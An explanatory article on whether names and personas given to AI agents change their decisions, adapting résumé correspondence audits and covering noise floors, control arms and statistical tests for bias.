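# Do assigned names and personas change the decisions of AI agents?

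## What it means to give an agent a name or a persona

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task on someone's behalf. The people who build one often give it an identity, such as a human name, a gender, a job or a temperament. Whether that identity changes the agent's decisions is an empirical question. For example, a company might set up an agent to buy forty office chairs within three weeks for at most $200 each, and allow it to haggle. The company could run the agent twice with identical instructions except for the opening line, which is "Your name is Emily" in one run and "Your name is Jamal" in the other, and compare how the agent responds when a supplier offers the chairs at $190 each.

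Suppose the agent accepts as Emily but holds out for $180 as Jamal. This pair of runs shows very little, because two runs under the name Emily might have differed in the same way. The name changes the decision if, over many runs, the agent accepts at different rates as Emily and as Jamal, and the gap is wider than the gap between two batches of runs with the same prompt. A claim about gender or ethnicity needs more evidence. Emily and Jamal differ in both, so comparing them can't separate the two effects, and the gap would have to recur with other names and other purchases before anyone could rule out a quirk of one particular name. This reasoning comes from the correspondence audit, in which researchers send employers matching applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

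### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. On its own, a model therefore only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. For example, the model writes a command to offer a supplier $180, other software carries out the command, and the supplier's reply is added to the text for the model to continue.

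*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for AI that plans towards goals, handles tasks with several uncertain steps and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly describes agents as directing their own processes and use of tools. Researchers who study personas often use the word more broadly. They count a model that plays a single round of a bargaining game without tools as an agent, because it makes a choice they can record.

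Developers put an agent's standing instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation and that the model receives with every request. A name or persona naturally goes there too. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends setting a role in the system prompt, adds that even one sentence makes a difference, and gives the example "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." Some experimenters put the persona in the conversation instead. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, began each task with a user message of the form "From now on, you are a [ROLE]", followed by a scripted reply in which the model offers its help. In both cases, the model processes the few tokens that describe the persona together with the rest of its input, such as a budget, a deadline or a supplier's offer, so the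 persona could in principle affect any choice the agent makes.

The random draw of tokens is the main reason why one prompt can lead to different choices, and a setting known as the temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, an entry in a reference work for programmers, gives the arithmetic: the software divides each token's raw score by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. For a token with score $z_i$, at temperature $T$, the probability is

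$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose an agent has only two possible continuations, "accept" with a score of 2 and "counter" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it accepts in 73% of runs. Halving the temperature raises that share to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. So at a temperature of 1, the agent would turn down the $190 offer in about one run out of four even if its name stayed the same.

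Low temperatures reduce this variation without removing it. In the University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a teaching page, a model asked three times for an unconventional cat name at a temperature of 0.2 includes Sir Whiskerflame in every answer but words each answer differently. Output can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of this remaining variation to server load. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because the numbers are rounded, adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and everything the agent writes afterwards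 builds on that token.

Experimenters cannot set the temperature to zero on several recent models. Anthropic rejects any temperature but the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, and tells developers that zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. An error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows the same restriction on gpt-5-mini. To compare the names Emily and Jamal on such a model, experimenters have to run each prompt many times and compare how often the model makes each decision.

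### From bare names to stated traits

Personas differ in how much of the decision they already specify. A bare name, such as "Your name is Jamal", does not mention chairs or prices. It does not even state that the agent is a man or Black, so any such link has to come from patterns in the model's training text. An explicit label, such as "you are a woman", states the attribute but still does not mention the purchase. Fifteen of the 23 personas that Cao and colleagues tested are of this kind, including Female, Muslim, Asian and "from Africa".

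Their other eight personas were professions, from Laborer to CEO. An occupation or a social status can also act as an instruction about the task. "You are a farmer" has no more to do with buying office chairs than a name does, but procurement managers negotiate prices as part of their job, so a developer who writes "You are a procurement manager" presumably wants the agent to do some negotiating.

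A trait persona states a disposition, which partly specifies how the agent should decide. Suppose a second supplier offers the chairs at $170 but has a record of late deliveries. An agent with "you are risk-tolerant" in its prompt picks that supplier more often than an agent without the line. It is following the developer's instruction, and the developer could fairly complain if the line made no difference. If the line were "Your name is Jamal" instead and the agent still picked the risky supplier more often, the instructions would not explain the shift, because they don't mention risk.

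Some researchers use trait personas explicitly to adjust how agents behave. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), which compares agents with people, uses eight written personas ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Each pairs an attitude towards risk with an intention about what to do when a choice carries risk, and none mentions the game used to test them. To check whether the personas changed the agents' taste for risk, the experimenters gave each persona to 50 agents, had every agent play 120 rounds of a foraging game with predators, and estimated the agents' taste for risk from their choices.

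Personas in bargaining experiments often describe how the agent should behave. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) gives a seller agent a set of personality adjectives and tells it to reflect on that personality as it negotiates. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), which pits buyer agents against seller agents, buyers with an altruistic persona often paid more and won only about 44% of their games. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 procurement negotiations between agents built on nine models. The patience written into the prompt accounted for 90% of the explained variance in how the two sides divided the gains, and a developer can set it to any level, whatever delay costs the firm. This matters to anyone deploying a purchasing agent, but it isn't evidence about whether an agent named Emily buys differently from one named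 Jamal.

Stated traits do not always have much effect either. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) tested personas such as "methodical and thorough" on tasks with the same decision structure but different stories. The story explained 5 to 31 times more of the variance in behavior than the persona did, and the paper recommends personas that name concrete actions. The order from bare name to trait persona therefore ranks personas by how much of a change in behavior their instructions can explain, but it is a poor predictor of which persona will change behavior most.

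### Whose name it is

The name Jamal can enter the chair purchase in four different places, and each one poses a different question.

| Whose name | Line in the prompt | What a gap between Emily and Jamal would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself (the decider) | "Your name is Jamal." | The agent buys differently under its own name |
| The counterpart | "The supplier's sales representative is Jamal." | The agent drives a harder bargain with some people than with others |
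| The person judged | "Jamal has requested a $600 chair for back pain. Approve or refuse." | The agent grants some people's requests more readily |
| The user | "You are buying on behalf of Jamal." | The agent serves some customers differently |

A counterpart has a stake in the deal and can answer back, whereas the person judged only receives the verdict. Most name audits of language models concern the person judged, typically swapping the name on a résumé and recording whether the model still recommends an interview. Their results do not carry over to cases where the model making the decision is the one given the name. A model that marks down Jamal's résumé treats a third party worse, while a model that haggles harder when it is named Jamal would be acting out some association with the name. Either could happen without the other.

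Research on the user's name is a separate body of work. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, distinguish studies in which a model impersonates someone from studies in which it answers someone whose identity the prompt reveals. Their own experiments are of the second kind. In one example, Gemma-3-27B's own identity stays the same, but it answers a question "yes" when the prompt describes no user or gives the user a man's name, and "no" when the prompt gives the user a woman's name.

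A description of the user can also serve as an instruction. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) examines shopping agents that receive a verbal description of the consumer and no numerical limits, so they must infer from the description what to buy. An agent that buys cheaper chairs for a user described as "frugal" is following an indirect instruction. Some prompts are ambiguous about whose persona they assign. In "You are negotiating as Jamal", Jamal could be the agent or the agent's client, so an experimenter who uses this line cannot tell afterwards which of the two produced the result.

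### Preference, skill and wording

A name or persona might change what an agent chooses, how well it performs, or only how it expresses itself. For an agent buying forty chairs, whether to accept $190 or hold out for $180 is a matter of preference, since a sensible buyer could do either. Adding up the cost of the chairs is a matter of skill, since only one total is correct. If the agent writes the supplier a warmer email but still agrees to $190, only its wording has changed.

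Cao and colleagues measured skill. In one of their tests, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played a competitive card game and scored 78.2 with no persona and 59.1 with the persona "from America". On WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy products that meet a customer's requirements, it scored 58.2 both with and without that persona. These scores don't directly measure preferences. The lower score in the card game could come from poorer reasoning or from a bolder style of play that loses more often, and distinguishing the two would require a record of the individual moves.

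A persona prompt can change a model's skill as well as its wording. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Polignano and colleagues varied the system prompt of an Italian language model, with "You are a pirate" among the variants. According to the paper, the model's claims about its identity, its style of reasoning and its accuracy in arithmetic all changed. The model prompted as a pirate sometimes came surprisingly close to the right square root, while the default prompt produced the largest error.

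Changes in wording are the easiest effect of a persona to notice and to over-interpret. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of personas in clinical decisions, cites earlier research finding that personalities assigned by prompt show up on personality questionnaires, but that these self-reports are dissociated from behavior when the two are compared trait by trait. An agent may describe itself as cautious and still pick the supplier with the late deliveries. Experimenters studying decisions therefore have to record the price and the supplier, and measure the tone of the emails separately. Tone and decisions are harder to separate in a live negotiation, because a supplier may answer a warmer email with a better offer. Emily could then pay less than Jamal even though both would have responded identically to the same offer.

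### Agents at work and agents that stand in for people

Names and personas turn up in two main settings, one of which is agents that do real work. Eric Kelleher, president and chief operating officer of the software company Okta, has given agents on his team the names Leo, Sloan, Hank and Walker, and Fortune (2026) reports that they appear in business reviews alongside the human staff. In a Boston Consulting Group study that Fortune (2026) also covered, nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union presented AI as a teammate or employee, and more than 20% listed agents on the organization chart. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office for a week, with an AI on each side of the deal. People probably name working agents for the benefit of those around them, and are unlikely to mean the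 name as guidance on how to do the job.

In the other setting, the agent stands in for a person. Researchers give a model a persona and record its answers or moves in place of a human participant's, to try out a survey or study how a group might behave. They want the persona to matter, because a simulated population in which everyone bargains alike would be of little use. The same Emily and Jamal prompts could serve in either setting. A procurement department would use them to buy chairs, and an economist might use them to study how buyers of different backgrounds haggle. Whether a difference in results between the two names is a fault therefore depends partly on who is running the agent and why.

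## How a correspondence audit works, and how to apply it to an agent's own name

A correspondence audit tests whether a name reduces an applicant's chance of an interview. Researchers invent the applicants, so they control everything on the page. Hiring records cannot show the effect of a name directly, because real applicants named Emily and Lakisha also differ in schooling, experience and other things that an employer sees but a researcher may not. An audit also works when a language model takes the employer's place. With some changes, it can test what happens when the model itself is given the name.

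### The field experiments

The best-known audit is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). From July 2001 to May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. For most ads, they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They then counted callbacks, meaning phone messages or emails asking the applicant to an interview.

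Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. That is about one callback for every 10 résumés with White-sounding names and one for every 15 with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, differences in experience or schooling cannot explain the gap.

Random assignment does not settle what an employer reads into the name, though. As *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out, a name rarely signals one clean attribute, and "Latoya" may suggest a social class as well as a race. To make sure that their names at least conveyed race, Bertrand and Mullainathan took them from Massachusetts birth records and asked 30 people in Chicago about each one. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but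 which many people did not read that way. Even with such checks, an audit measures the effect of names that correlate with race and not of race itself, as Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) stress in *What's in a Name?*

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Each job received up to four pairs of applications, with one Black-sounding and one White-sounding name in each pair. They used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, compared with nine in the earlier study, and never sent the same company the same name twice. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names.

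The gap varied considerably between companies. For gender, the average gap was close to zero, but some companies favored men and others favored women. Real effects in opposite directions can therefore cancel out in an average. The same could happen with an agent whose name makes it bolder when buying chairs and more cautious when choosing a courier.

### Language models in the employer's place

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, took the files of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. They drew the names from lists of twenty per combination and changed pronouns and titles to match. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the applicants from 1 to 5. On average, the models rated women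 moderately higher than men, and they generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models, in separate prompts, to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended identity at rates mostly above 90%. Without such a check, an experimenter who finds no gap cannot tell whether the model ignored the applicant's race or never inferred it from the name.

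Other audits of that period found gaps in the opposite direction. Salinas and colleagues asked models for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer that person for a bicycle, and the advice was least favorable for names associated with Black women. The two studies used different tasks, models and names, so it is hard to trace the disagreement to a single cause.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave the same hiring task to fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The table gives the results for seven of the models. A positive gap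 favors White-sounding names.

| Model | Release | Gap (percentage points) | Pairs with "yes" for the White-sounding name only | Pairs with "yes" for the Black-sounding name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | 1,099 | 1,183 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
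| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo nearly matches the one Kline and colleagues measured among employers. None of the thirteen later models significantly favored White-sounding names. Nine significantly favored Black-sounding names, though two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the bias and then brought it closer to zero. The reversal is fairly clear, but it rests on a single model from 2023. The return towards zero is much less clear, because GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black-sounding names. A result from a 2023 model is a poor guide to a current one, and this probably applies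 to an agent's own name too.

The last two columns show why the direction of a change matters. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two names different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396. But GPT-5.4-mini's changes went almost equally often in each direction, so they left practically no gap between the names.

### Giving the name to the decider

In all of these audits, the name belongs to someone other than the decision-maker. Gao and colleagues told every model that it was a hiring manager but didn't give it a name. To test the effect of an agent's own name, researchers can keep the applicant's file the same and add a name to the instruction, as in "You are Emily Walsh, a hiring manager." For the purchasing agent, the wording of the supplier's $190 offer stays identical, and only the line "Your name is Emily" changes.

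The effect is the average decision under the names of group A minus the average decision under the names of group B. Let $Y_{tnr}$ be the decision in task $t$, under name $n$, in run $r$, with 1 for accepting an offer and 0 for holding out. With $T$ tasks, $N$ names in each group and $R$ runs of every prompt, the effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n \in A}\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}Y_{tnr} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n \in B}\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}Y_{tnr}\right]$$

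Suppose the agent accepts the $190 offer in 72% of runs under White-sounding names and in 68% under Black-sounding names. The expression in brackets is +4 percentage points for that task. If a task about choosing a courier gives −4 points, the average, $\Delta$, is zero even though the names affect the agent's decisions in both tasks. The experimenter should therefore report the gap for each task as well as the average.

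The experimenter first chooses several names for each group. The groups should differ only in the attribute under study, so a test of ethnicity would compare Emily with Lakisha and Greg with Jamal, instead of Emily with Jamal. Twenty names per group, as in the audit by Gaebler and colleagues, is reasonable. The experimenter can also repeat their check by asking the model what each name suggests, but in a separate session, because the question might change how the agent behaves.

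The agent should then do every task under every name. If the agent bought chairs only as Emily and chose couriers only as Lakisha, nobody could separate the effect of the name from that of the task. Salinas and colleagues built their audit this way, with 40 names, 42 prompts and 100 runs of each combination, for a total of 168,000 answers.

The experiment also needs three control arms, which are versions of the prompt without a human name, because comparing two groups of names cannot show whether having a name changes the agent's decisions.

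| Arm | Added line | What the arm makes it possible to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No name | None | How the agent decides without any added line |
| Filler | "The door is green." | The effect of extra words that have nothing to do with identity |
| Neutral name | "Your name is Agent 7." | The effect of having a label that suggests no gender or ethnicity |
| Human names | "Your name is Emily.", "Your name is Lakisha." and so on | The effect of a human name, and of the group it suggests |

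Suppose the agent accepts the offer in 60% of runs with no added line, 66% with the filler, 66% as Agent 7, and 70% with human names from either group. The extra words account for six points and a human name for four more, while the ethnicity the name suggests makes no difference. An experimenter who compared only named agents with unnamed ones would attribute all ten points to the name.

The audit includes a filler arm because small changes in wording can affect decisions by themselves. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) tested this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. Short, neutral instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed the split only slightly for most models, though not for Mixtral. Some longer system prompts changed it much more, but not in every model, so the experimenter has to measure the effect of wording separately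 for each one. The filler should also have as many tokens as the line it replaces, and an uncommon name may use more tokens than a common one. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) includes a length-matched control of this kind in an audit of how agents judge people.

Labels that suggest no gender or ethnicity can have effects of their own. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) grouped different models under either neutral labels or their real model names and compared their patterns of behavior. The average similarity was 0.56 with neutral labels and 0.77 with real names, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. The agents also knew who else was in the group, so their own label may not have caused the change. Still, it would be unwise to treat "Agent 7" as no name, or to rely on a single neutral label.

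The outcome should be one decision that the agent carries out as an action, such as a command to accept the offer or to send a counteroffer. This is a crude measure, as a callback is. Bertrand and Mullainathan list the use of callbacks among the weaknesses of their study because a callback does not show who would have got the job or at what wage. But recording a single action keeps the case the same until the agent decides. If the negotiation continued with a live supplier, the supplier's replies could differ between runs, and the agents would no longer face the same offer. The supplier should not see the agent's name either.

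The experimenter should also use the settings the agent will work under. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical agents, explains why temperature matters. Suppose a name raises the probability of accepting from 49% to 51%. At a temperature of zero, the agent switches from never accepting to always accepting, while with ordinary sampling the acceptance rate rises by only two percentage points. A name that raises the probability from 55% to 95% has no effect at temperature zero but raises the acceptance rate by forty points with sampling. Gao and colleagues ran all their models at zero, so their gaps may be larger or smaller than those of a screening tool that samples its answers.

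Finally, the experimenter should fix the analysis before seeing any results, as Kline and colleagues did with a registered plan. An audit of ten tasks for both gender and ethnicity involves twenty comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of them will look significant by chance. The plan should specify the names, the tasks, the number of runs, the main comparison and how to handle unusable answers. Gao and colleagues left out any reply that contained neither "yes" nor "no". Leaving out such replies is harmless if they are equally common under every name, but it could distort the result if an agent named Jamal is more likely to ask a question instead of deciding.

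### Why more runs cannot replace more names

An experiment that uses only one name per group can give a misleading result, even if it runs the model thousands of times. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, résumés with the name Emily got callbacks 7.9% of the time and those with the name Ebony 9.6%, so an experiment with only these two names would have pointed in the opposite direction from the full study. Callback rates ranged from 7.9% (Emily) to 13.1% (Kristen) among White-sounding women's names, and from 2.2% (Aisha) to 9.6% (Ebony) among Black-sounding ones.

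Much of that spread may be chance, because each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés. With a model, the experimenter can almost eliminate this kind of chance by repeating the test. Running the agent 10,000 times under each name would show whether it decides differently as Emily than as Ebony. Any difference might still have nothing to do with ethnicity, because the model might associate Emily with a particular novelist or Ebony with a magazine. More runs make the estimate for those two names more precise but add no information about other names.

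The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an estimate, makes the point in numbers. Suppose the true acceptance rates of names within a group vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and single decisions under one name vary with a standard deviation of $s$. For one task, the standard error of the gap between the groups is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{s^2}{R}\right)}$$

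More runs per name shrink only the term with $s$, while more names shrink both terms. Suppose $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points and the acceptance rate is about 70%, which makes $s$ about 46 points. Using one name per group with 10,000 runs each gives a standard error of 7.1 points. Using twenty names per group with 100 runs each reduces it to 2.1 points with a fifth as many runs in total. An experimenter who used one name per group and treated every run as independent evidence about the group would calculate a standard error of 0.65 points. A seven-point difference caused by one particular name would then look like very strong evidence of a group effect.

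Each experiment should measure how much results vary between names in the same group. Kline and colleagues found no reliable differences between first names of the same race and sex, which suggests that employers responded mainly to the group. Salinas and colleagues likewise concluded that a few unusual names did not cause the gaps they found. Both studies tested names of people other than the decision-maker, and an agent's own name could have a different effect. Results may also vary between tasks, so testing twenty names on one chair purchase may support a claim about that purchase but not about purchasing in general.

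### What changes when the decider is a model

Matching cases is easier with a model than with an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under four names would notice, so field researchers have to vary the content and layout. Kline and colleagues also left a day or two between pairs of applications to the same job. An experimenter can give a model exactly the same case any number of times, provided the model keeps no record of earlier runs. In *Computer says 'no'*, Lippens (2024) audited ChatGPT this way, sending it otherwise identical applications one at a time.

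Hiding the purpose of the experiment may be harder. When Lippens showed ChatGPT two nearly identical applicants side by side, it pointed out that they differed in ethnic background and declined to rate them on that basis when asked. It did not respond this way when shown one application at a time. A reversed audit also shows the agent only one name per run, but a current model might still recognize a test from other clues, such as an unusually tidy offer from a supplier who never writes again. The audit will then understate the name's effect at work if the model takes extra care to ignore its name, and overstate it if the model treats the name as a role to play. The control arms can't remove this problem, but realistic tasks reduce it.

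Comparing human recruiters named Emily with recruiters named Lakisha would reveal little about the effect of the names themselves, because the recruiters' lives also differ. An experimenter can avoid this problem with a model by assigning its name at random. The experiment then measures the effect of a line in a prompt, and it cannot show how people called Lakisha decide. A gap between names also need not mean that anyone has suffered discrimination, since an agent that accepts $190 more often when it is named Lakisha may only make its company pay more for chairs.

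### The closest study so far

A search of the preprint literature found no study that applies this full design to a current model. The closest is *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which had seven agents play Werewolf. In this game, hidden werewolves kill a player each night, and the whole group votes each day on whom to eliminate. All the agents ran on GLM-3, an older model in the same family as the GLM-5.1 in the résumé audit. In each of 70 repetitions, the agents received the names Scott, Timothy, Kenneth, Keith, Judith, Mildred and Elizabeth in random order. The experimenters compared each agent's choice when its own name was in the prompt with its choice at the same point in the game without the name.

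In every role, more than half of the votes changed. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model infers gender from names and discriminates accordingly. The evidence is weak because they do not report how often the vote changed when they ran the same prompt twice. An agent that picked at random among five players would change its vote in four out of five reruns. They also had no filler arm, and a changed vote has no direction, so it cannot distinguish the effect of male names from that of female ones. The agents could also see the other players' names, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes partly to those.

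Other experiments cover parts of the question. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) reports 14,000 games of a small version of Mafia, which is the same game under another name. Agents called Bob won 55.96% of their games and agents called Diana won 53.76%. But winning depends on how the other players vote, and the paper attributes the gap to how much those players trust each name, so the gap isn't evidence that Bob and Diana decided differently. Cao and colleagues assigned the identity to the agent making the decisions, but they used explicit labels and measured task scores.

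The number of prompts is unlikely to be an obstacle. Testing twenty names in each of two groups on ten tasks, with fifty runs of each name-task combination, takes 20,000 short prompts, plus the control arms. Lippens sent 34,560 applications through ChatGPT in about eight hours in June 2023.

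## How to tell a name effect from random variation

Suppose an experimenter has run the purchasing agent thousands of times under forty names. The simplest summary of the results is the flip rate, the share of matched pairs in which the decision changes. The flip rate is easy to misread because the agent does not always make the same choice twice, so many decisions will differ between names even if the names have no effect.

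### How often an agent disagrees with itself

If the agent accepts the $190 offer in 70% of runs, two runs of the same prompt will produce different decisions 42% of the time, because either the first accepts and the second holds out (0.7 × 0.3) or the reverse (0.3 × 0.7). An experimenter who changed the name from Emily to Lakisha in 100 pairs of runs should therefore expect about 42 pairs to differ even if the agent ignores its name. In general, an agent that accepts with probability $p$ has a noise floor, the share of pairs that differ by chance, of $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% for an agent that accepts half the time and 18% for one that accepts 90% of the time. Readers cannot interpret a count of changed votes, like the one Zhang and colleagues reported for Werewolf, without knowing the noise floor.

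The rate at which identical runs disagree, or the floor, varies too much across decisions and models to guess. *Instability Floors* tested a small Claude model on sixteen invented medical cases, running each ten times and recording six yes-or-no decisions per case. Pairs of identical runs disagreed 8.7% of the time overall, but the rate was only 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the developer nor the size of the model predicted it. The Claude model's disagreement all came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, since the other 75 came out the same way all ten times.

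A flip rate close to the floor does not show that the name is harmless, either. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the acceptance rates under two names, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ the corresponding noise floors. The expected flip rate between the names is

$$d = p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A) = \frac{f_A+f_B}{2} + (p_A-p_B)^2$$

The flip rate between two names exceeds the average of their floors by only the square of the difference in acceptance rates. If the agent accepts 70% of the time as Emily and 60% as Lakisha, the flip rate is 46% and the average floor is 45%, so a ten-point difference in acceptance adds one point to the flip rate. An experimenter who measures the floor under only one name can be misled even more. If the agent instead accepts 90% of the time as Lakisha, the flip rate is 34%, which is below Emily's floor of 42% even though the name changes the acceptance rate by twenty points.

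Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave medical cases to 17 models in 24 configurations and varied the patient's race and sex through either a stated label or a name. Changing the patient's identity typically changed the answer only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt. For a yes-or-no decision, this excess is the square of the shift in probability, so a shift of about seven points would produce it (0.07² ≈ 0.005). The study's stronger evidence is its comparison of average answers, in which none of the 1,386 differences between patient groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

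The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If a name has no effect, changes in either direction are equally likely, so the experimenter can count the changes in each direction and use McNemar's test to check whether the split could be due to chance. In the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo's split is about 14 standard deviations from even, and GPT-5.4-mini's is less than one.

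A persona can also change how much an agent's decisions vary between identical runs. *Consistent but Biased* simulated a hospital department in which one agent chaired the discussion and decided whether to operate. Without a persona, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs, and all three runs agreed in half of the cases. With an autocratic persona, written as rules of conduct, the chair chose to operate immediately in 93% of runs. Full agreement rose to between 85% and 90% of cases under that persona and an avoidant one, but there was no rise after the researchers corrected for chance. An agent that makes one choice in 93% of runs will make it three times in a row in 80% of cases by chance alone. Experimenters therefore need to measure random variation separately for each persona.

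### Why six groups differ more than two runs

Many audits compare more than two groups, which can also make noise look like bias. In AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues had models judge job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each invented profile appeared under six names, one for every combination of three ethnic groups (White, Black and Hispanic) and two genders. An early draft divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and interpreted the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. The researchers later showed that nearly all of it came from comparing six scores with two, because random variation alone tends to produce a larger gap between the highest and lowest of six scores than between two.

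Three scores are enough to see the problem. The gap between the highest and lowest of three scores is exactly half the sum of the three pairwise differences, so on average it is 1.5 times a single pairwise difference. This holds even if the scores are pure noise. For $k$ scores, let $F(x)$ be the probability that a score is at or below $x$. The point $x$ lies between the lowest and highest scores unless all $k$ scores are at or below it or all are above it. Adding up the probability over all values of $x$ gives the average spread:

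$$E[R_k] = \int \left[1 - F(x)^k - (1-F(x))^k\right]dx$$

Suppose a model scores the same résumé, with the same name, several times, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, two scores will differ by 5.6 points, and the highest and lowest of six will differ by 12.7 points. For any standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores is $1.128\sigma$ for two scores and $2.534\sigma$ for six, which is 2.25 times as large.

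The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. A purchasing agent that accepts 70% of offers will give mixed answers across six names in 88% of cases, compared with 42% for two names. The relative increase is larger when one answer is rare. At an acceptance rate of 10%, mixed answers are 2.6 times as common with six names as with two.

The quick correction is to divide the ratio by 2.25, which reduces the draft's ratio from 2.4 to about 1.07. Morla and colleagues preferred to build the comparison from repeated runs. They measured how much each profile's score varied when nothing changed, simulated six scores with that amount of variation, and used the average spread of the simulated scores as the floor. This method doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, 32 exceeded the floor under the original method and only 10 under the corrected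 one.

Comparing spreads cannot show whether the same group keeps coming last, so the researchers added a randomization test. For each profile, they shuffled the six group labels among the six scores, then recalculated every group's average across all profiles. They repeated this 10,000 times. If names have no effect, the range of the real group averages should be typical of the ranges from the shuffles. The p-value is the probability of a range at least as wide as the real one if names have no effect, and the share of shuffles that produce such a range approximates it.

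The shuffling has to stay within each profile because some applicants are stronger than others. A test based on the average spread between each profile's highest and lowest scores would always return a p-value of 1, because shuffling labels within a profile doesn't change those scores.

### The results of AgentFairBench

The benchmark covers 7,909 decisions by three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights. In four versions of the prompt, the model had to decide directly, reason first, simulate a panel of two reviewers, or say whether it wanted more information. A fifth version added a neutral instruction about as long as the request to reason. The main analysis covers 34 combinations of model, task and prompt.

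Only two combinations, both from Llama, had a spread clearly above the corrected noise floor, one in hiring and one in lending. The randomization test found no consistent order among the groups in either case. Llama's answers vary so little between repeated runs that its noise floor is hard to estimate, and the researchers do not rely on these two results.

Four other combinations remained significant in the randomization test after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, three on Claude models and one on Llama. In each, names that suggest White men received the lowest average score. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, which is small compared with the variation between repeated runs. In one of the four, the gap also appeared in the decisions. When asked to decide directly, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of applicants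 with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names.

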